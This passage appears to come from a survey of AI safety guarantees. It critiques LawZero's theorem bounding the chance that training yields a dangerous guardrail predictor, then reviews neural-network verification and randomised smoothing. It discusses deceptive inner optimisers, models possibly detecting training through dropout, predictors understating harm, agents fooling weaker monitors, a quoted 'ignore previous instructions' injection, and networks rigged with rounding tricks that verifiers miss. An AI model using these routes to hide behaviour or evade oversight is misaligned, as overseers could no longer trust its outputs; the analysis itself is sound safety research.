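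A conference version of the paper appeared in 2020. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), thanks Dai and Christiano for their feedback, but its safety theorem still depends on a formal assumption. The supporting evidence has moved from an appendix into the main text. In the 2019 paper, that evidence came from a public leaderboard of programs that learn to play games and control simulated machines. Among programs with above-average scores, those for larger environments used more memory, which fits the idea that a bigger world takes more memory to model. But the assumption has to hold for the most compact model that any program could express, and the leaderboard contains only programs that people chose to write.

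## Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

Training always stops before a network matches the posterior exactly, so a proof that the ideal predictor is safe does not cover the network people would use. For imperfect networks, the central theorem of the LawZero paper by Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that a training run produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the named harm by more than A_safe. The probability is over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The bound holds at every step, so it also covers a run that developers stop early.

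### Loss bands

Untrained networks give near-random answers, so the share of them that are dangerous is a poor guide to the share among trained networks. The theorem therefore compares predictors with similar error. A loss band is the set of predictors whose training error falls in the same narrow range, such as 0.10 to 0.11. Error here means a predictor's distance from the posterior, measured over every permitted question. Developers can only estimate this distance from samples.

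Two quantities describe the dangerous predictors in these bands:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how far training can multiply that share within a band.

In the invented example below, C_bad is 10.

| Band | Dangerous share at initialisation | Share of trained predictors in this band | Highest dangerous share after training |
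|---|---|---|---|
| High error | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 in a million |
| Medium error | 4 in a million | 9% | 40 in a million |
| Low error | 2 in a million | 90% | 20 in a million |

R_shell is 4 in a million, so the theorem implies that the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 10 × 4 = 40 in a million.

### The proof

Write A for the set of dangerous predictors, B for a band, and νₜ for probabilities after t steps of training.

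1. Every predictor lies in exactly one band, so νₜ(A) is the sum over all bands of νₜ(B) × νₜ(A | B).
2. By the definition of C_bad, νₜ(A | B) is at most C_bad times the band's dangerous share at initialisation.
3. By the definition of R_shell, that initial share is at most R_shell.
4. Each term in the sum is therefore at most νₜ(B) × C_bad × R_shell. The probabilities νₜ(B) add up to 1, so

νₜ(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

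The theorem follows from simple algebra, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It does not use Bayes' rule or consequence-invariant training, and it holds even if the developer sets out to cause harm. Suppose 1 predictor in a million is dangerous in every band at initialisation, and the developer's training always produces a dangerous one. C_bad is then a million, and the theorem gives a correct upper bound of 100 per cent on the chance of danger.

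The formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, which is almost automatic with a finite number of bands, but a useful guarantee needs C_bad × R_shell to be small. That depends on dangerous predictors being rare in every band at initialisation and on training not making them much more common. Nobody has proved either premise for a real system.

If the ideal predictor fails the guardrail adequacy condition, most predictors very close to it are probably dangerous too. R_shell would then be close to 1, and the bound would be useless.

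### Ten thousand errors or one flaw

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the restriction to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. A random network makes many errors, but they rarely all contribute to the same harmful plan.

Bengio and colleagues' main example is a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many previously healthy users. They assume that this requires the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

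The bound depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that 1 predictor in 1,000 has a single flaw, such as treating gradual influence as harmless, that causes all 10,000 errors. Then at least 1 predictor in 1,000 is dangerous. Each error could still have a rate of 1 per cent, with unrelated mistakes making up the rest, so measuring the errors one at a time would not reveal the shared flaw.

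Shared flaws are likely in a neural network because the same weights produce every answer. Similarly, backup generators may fail independently in ordinary use but all stop at once if the basement they share floods. The exponent should therefore count independent causes of error. With five such causes at 1 per cent each, the share is 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1 per cent for a single cause.

Bengio and colleagues call the independent calculation a heuristic, and their theorem does not rely on it. Their more technical appendix counts only independent errors. But nobody has shown how many independent errors it would take to cause a harm like this one.

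A flaw that affects 10,000 answers should be easier for training to correct than a flaw that affects one, but it may still add very little to the average error. If training draws evenly on a trillion questions, 10,000 answers that are each wrong by 0.3 add about one billionth to the average squared error. LawZero's design requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight. If a million safety questions, including these 10,000, received 1 per cent of the weight, the flaw would add 0.000009, about 10,000 times as much but still very little. A dangerous predictor can therefore have a very low average error.

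### The geometric argument

The appendix also gives a geometric argument that dangerous predictors are rare. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each question. Predictors in a narrow band of total error have vectors of about the same length, so the vectors all end near a sphere. The argument assumes that these vectors point in every direction equally often.

Suppose there are 10,000 questions, of which 100 matter for the harm. On average, those 100 questions receive 1 per cent of the total squared error. Suppose also that a predictor is dangerous only if they receive at least 5 per cent. For d questions, an average share u and a required share v, the lemma bounds the dangerous fraction by e^(−dD/2), where

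D = v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

With u = 0.01 and v = 0.05, D is about 0.0413. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 206.5, so the bound is e^(−206.5), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰.

Other assumptions give very different results.

| Independent directions of error | Relevant to harm | Share of error needed for danger | Upper bound on dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |
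| 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |

The rows with 1,000 and 100 directions show how the bound changes when errors share causes. If errors on similar questions rise and fall together, 10,000 questions may amount to only 100 independent directions, and the bound becomes 13 per cent.

The last row bears on a central part of LawZero's case. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be extremely rare because the number of possible questions is astronomically large. But if the number of questions grows a hundredfold while the average error per question and the errors needed for harm stay the same, the share of total error needed for harm falls from 5 to 0.05 per cent, and the bound hardly changes. On these assumptions, dangerous predictors become rarer if the average error falls, because the harmful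 errors then have to be larger compared with the rest, but adding harmless questions does not have this effect.

The argument also assumes that no direction of error is more common than another. Predictors may well make larger errors on questions about harm, since disasters are rare and provide little data. If the typical squared error on the 100 harm questions were five times as large as elsewhere, those questions would account for 4.8 per cent of the total squared error on average, and more than a third of predictors would exceed the 5 per cent threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can fail in this way, and they treat the required rarity of dangerous predictors as an assumption.

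### Untrained predictors as guardrails

R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band, so a single band with a high share can make the bound useless. The bands with the highest error may have high shares because an untrained network might give every question a probability near 50 per cent. It would then predict the same risk of harm whether or not the guardrail released an output, so the guardrail would detect no increase and release everything.

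If the chatbot in the earlier example were manipulating its users, this guardrail would approve every reply. The chatbot would coordinate the manipulation itself, so the predictor would only need to fail to detect it for the harm to occur. Nearly all untrained predictors would then count as dangerous, and R_shell would be close to 1.

Bengio and colleagues note that starting near 50 per cent makes a network unlikely to predict a very low risk. This would help a guardrail that released an output only when its predicted risk was low in absolute terms, but not one that compares two risks.

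The paper's appendix also gives a version of the bound that weights each band separately by the chance that training ends there. For the invented numbers in the table above, this version gives 22 in a million instead of 40. If every predictor in the high-error band were dangerous but only one training run in a million ended there, that band would add only one in a million to the bound. This version is probably the better one for anyone applying the theorem to a finished predictor.

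### How far training could multiply the danger

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no direct way to select for dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, because within a band training responds to properties such as gradient size and the curvature of the loss, and some of these may happen to correlate with danger.

Bengio and colleagues measure this with a feature-localisation exponent, K. If dangerous predictors are e^K times as common among networks with a certain feature visible to training as they are in the whole band, training could multiply their share by up to e^K. The full bound for a band adds K and two other terms to the negative exponent from the geometric argument. All the values below except the first are invented.

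| Term | Illustrative value | Contribution to the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity within the band | Result of the geometric example | −206.5 |
| Different patterns of error that could cause the harm | One million | +13.8 |
| Bias in the random starting weights | Up to 1,000 times as many dangerous predictors | +6.9 |
| Accidental enrichment by training | K = 100 | +100 |

The exponent is −85.8, which gives a bound of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. So if dangerous predictors are as rare as in the geometric example, training could make them vastly more common and still be very unlikely to produce one.

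But the margin depends on constants that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues expect K to be on the order of the number of independent errors needed to cause the harm, which is 100 here. If K were 200, which is still of that order, the bound would exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing.

Training could also make coordinated errors more likely, even if it never rewards harm. A random network with low error probably makes scattered mistakes, because nothing links them. Gradient descent tends to find networks that apply what they have learned to similar questions, so their mistakes probably form patterns. A trained network that underestimates the harm from one slow manipulation may underestimate it for all of them. Even if training were equally likely to produce overestimates and underestimates of harm, that would only halve the chance of a harmful pattern.

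Bengio and colleagues propose to test for enrichment by checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict which networks in the same band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. A strong link would be evidence of a large K. They also suggest that adding controlled noise to training might dilute accidental concentrations, but leave the effect on C_bad to future work.

### What sampling can certify

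Developers could avoid relying on either premise by training many predictors independently and testing each one. If 3,000 runs produced no dangerous predictor, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that a run produces one would be about 1 in 1,000, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no cases in 3,000 runs only 5 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000).

Certifying a chance of one in a million would take about 3 million training runs, and no feasible number of runs could confirm a chance of 10⁻⁹⁰. Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the test never misses a dangerous predictor. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. Whether a predictor is dangerous depends on the expected harm from deploying it under the exact posterior. Nobody can compute this for a realistic system, so the test has to use a substitute.

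Small networks take little enough compute to train thousands of times, but the result would apply to large ones only if dangerous predictors didn't become more common with size. The study by Krueger and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, since on its simulated news site the extra influence on readers appeared only in the more accurate recommenders.

Sampling can refute a claim more easily than it can prove one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in random samples would disprove a claim that R_shell is tiny, but finding one by deliberate search would show only that it exists, since it might be the only one in a trillion.

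The bound applies to each training step separately. If developers save 100 versions during a run and pick one, the chance that their choice is dangerous could be up to 100 times the bound. The theorem would cover the choice directly only if the enrichment condition also held for the process of choosing.

### Bands that random networks almost never reach

Sampling random networks takes much less compute than training them, but it almost never produces one with low error. A network that guesses at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions gets them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The share of low-error networks that are dangerous matters most, because useful trained predictors have low error. But that share is a ratio of two extremely small probabilities, and in practice random sampling will never draw even one low-error network.

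Bengio and colleagues point to methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, with error taking the place of energy. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that it keeps moving between networks instead of settling on one. But a sampler that starts from a trained network may explore only nearby networks and miss a separate group of dangerous ones in the same error band.

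The theorem also does not cover any band that random initialisation can never reach. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that any set of predictors with zero probability at initialisation also has zero probability after training. This may not hold exactly in practice, because some common methods draw each starting weight from a limited range, and training can push weights outside it. Developers could use an unbounded distribution instead, but the low-error bands would remain far too rare to sample.

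### Goal-directed processes inside the network

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described how training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. This search process is called an inner optimiser. Its goal need not match the training objective, because training checks only the network's outputs. An inner optimiser in LawZero's predictor might usually answer accurately but underestimate harm whenever that served its goal.

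Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference to the theorem whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. To be dangerous, the predictor must still produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and they argue that such patterns are rare in every band and that training does not reward them. The theorem does cover inner optimisers in this sense, because it defines danger by effects.

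The objection weakens the argument for rarity more. An inner optimiser is a single cause that could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, since it would work out which answer served its goal each time. The argument then depends on how common such optimisers are among low-error networks. If specifying a harmful goal took 30 more bits than specifying honest reporting, and each bit halved the frequency, about one network in a billion would have such a goal. With 10 extra bits, about one in 1,000 would. These figures are only illustrative, but both are far larger than 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

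Bengio and colleagues point out that the predictor's lack of memory makes long plans harder, but some coordination doesn't need memory. The predictor uses the same weights for every question, so a fixed rule such as "report low risk whenever a reply makes the user more dependent" would produce consistent errors across all users.

A network could hide such behaviour during training more easily if it could tell when it was being trained. One possible clue is dropout, a common training technique that switches off some of a network's activations. In experiments described on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using either dropout or random noise. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, and when given examples in the prompt, they could learn to tell dropout from noise. The researchers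 discuss whether dropout could serve as a signal of training, but they did not show that any model uses it to behave differently.

### Knowledge the network does not express

A network's internal calculations may contain information that its answers leave out. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting a model to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a guardrail's internal activity might track a user's growing isolation while the guardrail reports that the chatbot's replies are safe.

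LawZero partly addresses this problem with the Explainer, which proposes statements. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities contribute to the final answer. Auditors can read the statements, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues argue that training therefore penalises any chain of reasoning that is plausible at every step but harmful in its conclusion.

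However, a predictor may be able to understate the probability of a harm while adding little to its error. Suppose a harm requires five events in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before. The probability of the harm is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If the predictor reports 60 per cent for each step, the calculated probability falls to 8 per cent. No single estimate looks absurd, and each adds only 0.04 to the squared error for that question. The design also lets the predictor answer directly, without the Explainer, which leaves no steps to inspect.

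Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem, since some internal knowledge may not be expressible in words. They argue that the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to harmful outputs, which the theorem limits. The algebra supports this, but the difficulty remains in R_shell and C_bad. They also describe the remaining danger as high-loss behaviour. This is doubtful, because 10,000 wrong answers can add very little to an average over a trillion questions.

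### Outside criticism

Much of the outside criticism of Scientist AI predates the July theorem. Commenters on AI safety forums asked, about a 2025 version of the design, how anyone would know that training had reached the best possible predictor rather than one nearly as good. The theorem is a partial answer because it applies at every level of error. Commenters also warned that selecting for accuracy could still produce a deceptive agent, which amounts to doubting that C_bad is small.

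The theorem doesn't cover another of their objections, that an agent may be able to fool a less capable predictor that monitors it. Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could be fooled if its data contained no sign of the agent's plan. Because the theorem measures harm by the same posterior, it would count that predictor as safe.

Responses published since July have mostly discussed the design as a whole rather than the proof. *AI Safety* (2026), a September paper, treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system and calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. This fits the theorem's limits, since separate checks can catch errors that the predictor's own harm estimates miss. The paper does not test whether R_shell or C_bad is small.

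### What the theorem leaves out

In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the paper, the organisation describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". Besides misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, interacting predictors, rigged priors or data, and hazards that the posterior misses, Bengio and colleagues exclude:

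- hostile questions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads
- the safety of agents built on top of the predictor
- corrections for limited data and computing power in the separate argument that the predictor will be accurate.

They expect the design to offer some protection against prompt injection. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the rewriting step records that someone wrote those words, and the predictor treats the record as evidence. This protection would not stop an attack on the rewriting step.

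The focus on coordinated harm also excludes serious accidents that a single wrong answer could cause. If one wrong answer about a laboratory procedure could start an epidemic, and 1 per cent of predictors gave that answer, then 1 per cent of predictors would be dangerous. With 100 such questions and independent errors, 63 per cent of predictors would get at least one wrong.

LawZero also goes further than the theorem when it concludes in its announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The bound uses the same R_shell for every band, so it does not show that a more accurate predictor is safer. The geometric argument supports that conclusion only if errors do not tend to cluster in questions about harm.

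### Progress by late 2026

As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have built or tested a predictor that meets the paper's requirements. The paper contains no experiments, and the method for rewriting the data is still missing. LawZero's research page listed three papers in late November, none of which presents a trained Scientist AI predictor. That list is incomplete, because it omits the July safety paper.

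Work on the components is under way. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, is offering places for winter 2027 on rewriting data and on estimating the uncertainty of partly trained models, according to its project description, *LawZero*. The uncertainty work uses synthetic environments. The rewriting project would test whether attributing statements to their sources reduces bias when some of the data come from unreliable AI agents. Both are useful, but neither would measure R_shell or C_bad.

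Money and computing power are becoming less of an obstacle. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero expects to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300m from Canada and Germany to develop the system. According to Be Giant's November promotional article, *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

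Those products may not meet the theorem's conditions. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product, but its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. The quickest way to build one would probably be to adapt a language model already trained on ordinary human text. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the predictor in their proof, which must train only on rewritten data, though they think experiments with adapted models could provide useful evidence.

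The starting point matters because R_shell describes predictors at initialisation. The case for it being small assumes random weights with no structure that could coordinate errors. An adapted language model starts with detailed knowledge of how people persuade and deceive each other, and perhaps with some of their aims. Dangerous predictors might be much more common among such models, even if every later step of training were consequence-invariant.

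## Proving properties of the finished network

LawZero's theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Once training ends, the network's weights are fixed, and people can try to prove properties of the network without assuming anything about how training chose those weights. Formal verification starts with a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tested.

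The most studied property is robustness. Let x* be an image that a network labels correctly, and let D be the set of all images within a distance ε of it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) express robustness as f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D, where f is the score of the original label minus the score of any other label. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of this kind. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier may approve a bad network, while an incomplete one may fail to approve a good network.

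### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a tiny risk score takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns y = 1 − max(0, x₁ − x₂). The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its designers want to prove that the score is at least 0.4 whenever x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval propagation works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

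1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. Both ends are positive, so the ReLU leaves the range as it is.
3. The score y therefore lies between 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The lower end is above 0.4, which proves the property for infinitely many pairs of inputs at once.

Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it does not track how quantities are related. If a network subtracts x from itself, the answer is always 0. With x between 0.4 and 0.6, interval propagation gives a range from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because it lets the two copies of x take different values. In a real network every input reaches the output along many paths, so this extra width grows from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything.

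### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound tightens the range by splitting the input set. If the first attempt fails, the verifier cuts the set in half and bounds each half separately, and it keeps cutting until every piece passes or it finds a counterexample. For x − x, the halves [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.6] each give a range of −0.1 to 0.1. After five rounds there are 32 pieces, and the range is within 0.00625 of zero.

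Dividing up the input ranges takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 32 parts makes about 34 million boxes. A verifier can instead split on the ReLUs, since each has only two cases. A positive input passes through, and a negative input becomes zero. Take y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation puts y between 0 and 2. Splitting on the sign of x gives the true maximum of 1, because the second term is zero when x is positive, the first is zero when x is negative, and the remaining term is at most 1.

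The leading verifiers track formulas as well as ranges. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which is the true maximum of the sum of the two functions, so no splitting is needed. Tracking formulas also lets x − x cancel to zero. These programs first bound a network with straight lines, and split only where the lines are too loose.

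In the worst case, verification cannot avoid the splitting. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, with an output that reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that verified every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

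### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Its inputs included the speed and course of two aircraft, and it advised either that there was no conflict or that the aircraft should turn. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course.

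The same networks are now an easy test. The yearly competition for verifiers uses 186 claims about them, and some of the original checks took days or never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 verifiers settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per claim. They proved 139 and disproved the other 47 by finding counterexamples.

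The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved or found a counterexample to 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track.

| Network | Parameters | Claim to check | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
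| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a region of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |

The winning verifier had less trouble with VGG-16, the largest network, than with transformers about 2,000 times smaller, so provability evidently doesn't depend on size alone. Some of the VGG-16 claims allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a known state. The designers of the transformer test had also removed the easy cases. Networks for recognising traffic signs, with about a million parameters, were even harder. No verifier proved any of the 45 claims about them, although the winner found counterexamples to 36.

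Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of classifiers in the competition was trained with recent methods of this kind. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the best of them labelled 84 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and for 66 per cent a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the correct label. For changes of up to 8/255, the best corresponding figures were 58 and 35 per cent, from two different networks. The proofs are also still slow. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of the 60,000 claims were undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

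### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier is a complicated program, and bugs in its code can make its verdict wrong. In one competition between verifiers, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Most of these answers (955) came from one unfinished program with a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The winner's error came in a test whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches would miss them.

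The transformer test shows how an error could go unnoticed. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, compared with 123 for the winner. The designers had left out the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably also have got full marks. ACT may have found a better method, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. Testing a verifier on problems with known answers is a sensible check before relying on its verdict alone.

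One entrant suggests that building verifiers may soon be the easy part of verification. A team at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came second, settled 3,108 claims in the main track and had no answers marked incorrect.

### Proofs about language models

The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, but the best current oracles are language models many thousands of times larger. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether the predicted next word stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 per cent of the samples at one setting, but was too small to rule out wrong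 certificates. With a factor of 2, the share certified fell to 40 per cent, and 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no wrong certificates, which is good evidence that the factor is large enough but doesn't prove it.

Guarantees are feasible for much larger models if they cover only a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt has a property that a program can check, such as not leaking an email address. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the method explores the likeliest ones and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the answers found so far without a leak total 90 per cent of the probability, and those with a leak total 4 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent is unexplored, so the chance of an answer without a leak is between 90 and 96 per cent. Further exploration can only narrow that range.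 The researchers tested the method on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private data.

This kind of result is useful for an oracle because it concerns what the model would output. But it covers only one prompt, so adding even a comma to the question requires a new calculation.

### Randomised smoothing

A different technique treats the network as a sealed box, which makes it practical for networks too large for bound propagation. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The central result of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*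 (2019) is that the answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90 per cent and p_B is 10 per cent, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. R is a straight-line distance over all the inputs together. In a small colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, it allows a change of about 3/255 in every value.

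The proof bounds how quickly p_A can fall as the input moves. Moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the network's answer changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement, because the cloud then crosses the boundary as fast as possible. For such a network, the probability of the original answer after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, this probability is 61 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and 50 per cent at 0.64.

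The same formula applies to a risk score between 0 and 1 if the system reports the average score over noisy copies. An average of 0.9 could not fall below 0.61 after a change of 0.5.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the system estimates p_A by sampling. It uses a cautious lower limit, but there is a small chance, often set at 0.1 per cent, that this limit is too high and the claimed radius is wrong. This chance of error applies to one finished network and one input, unlike the earlier bounds on the chance that a training run goes wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If the network gives the same answer for all of 10,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 99.93 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is 1.6 when σ is 0.5. A million copies would raise it only to about 2.2.

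The guarantee also applies to the smoothed system, not to the original network. To rely on it, users have to use the averaged answers, which take thousands of runs each and are less accurate when the right answer depends on details that the noise hides.

### The claim that containment is undecidable

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can decide whether a superintelligent machine will harm people, which might seem to rule out proofs of safety even in theory. Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

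1. Assume that a perfect harm checker exists, which says correctly whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
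5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

The argument is correct, but it concerns arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A fixed network that reads an input of limited size and returns a number is much simpler. It performs the same number of steps for every input and always stops. If the input is digital, it has finitely many possible values, so in principle someone could run the network on all of them and check the outputs.

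Checking every possible input is hopeless in practice. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs. If each is a 32-bit number, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10²² years. Verifiers settle most of the ACAS Xu claims in seconds because they handle whole regions of inputs at once. The obstacle for a static predictor is therefore the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce, rather than undecidability, which no method can overcome.

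The theorem also allows for checkers that leave some cases undecided. A checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless, so it would never approve a harmful one, though it would reject some harmless ones. People can also settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the search for "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that none of them ever stops, and a computer checked the proof.

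Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a fair point about machines that can write and run their own programs, but it is much weaker against an oracle, which might help with an epidemic by answering questions. The theorem could become relevant again if a scaffold let a network run in a loop with no limit on time or memory, because such a system can carry out any computation.

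### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A correct proof may not hold for the network in use, because the computer doesn't run exactly the network that the proof describes. Most verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while computers round each result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1.

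Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums of this kind. The results vary between computing environments, and some results trigger a hidden change that makes the network give wrong answers. One version of the network was 98 per cent accurate with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1 per cent accurate with 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, was 0.1 per cent accurate when given one image at a time and 98 per cent accurate when given ten together, because the number of images changed the order in which the software added the numbers.

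They then gave the rigged networks to eight well-known verifiers, including an earlier relative of the 2026 winner. All eight missed the version that depends on precision. They also missed the hardest of the three versions that depend on the order of operations, although none of the environments in the study triggered that version.

Earlier work had found related weaknesses. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes an efficient way to find inputs for which two verifiers' guarantees are false. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues misled verifiers by exploiting rounding errors in the verifiers' own calculations. Of these attacks, only the one by Szász and colleagues works against a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly, because it exploits the difference between the exact network and the one in use.

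Someone had to plant these faults, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain a weight of 2⁵³. For an honest developer, rounding probably matters only when an output is very close to a threshold. It matters much more if the judge doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights, which is when a proof would be most valuable.

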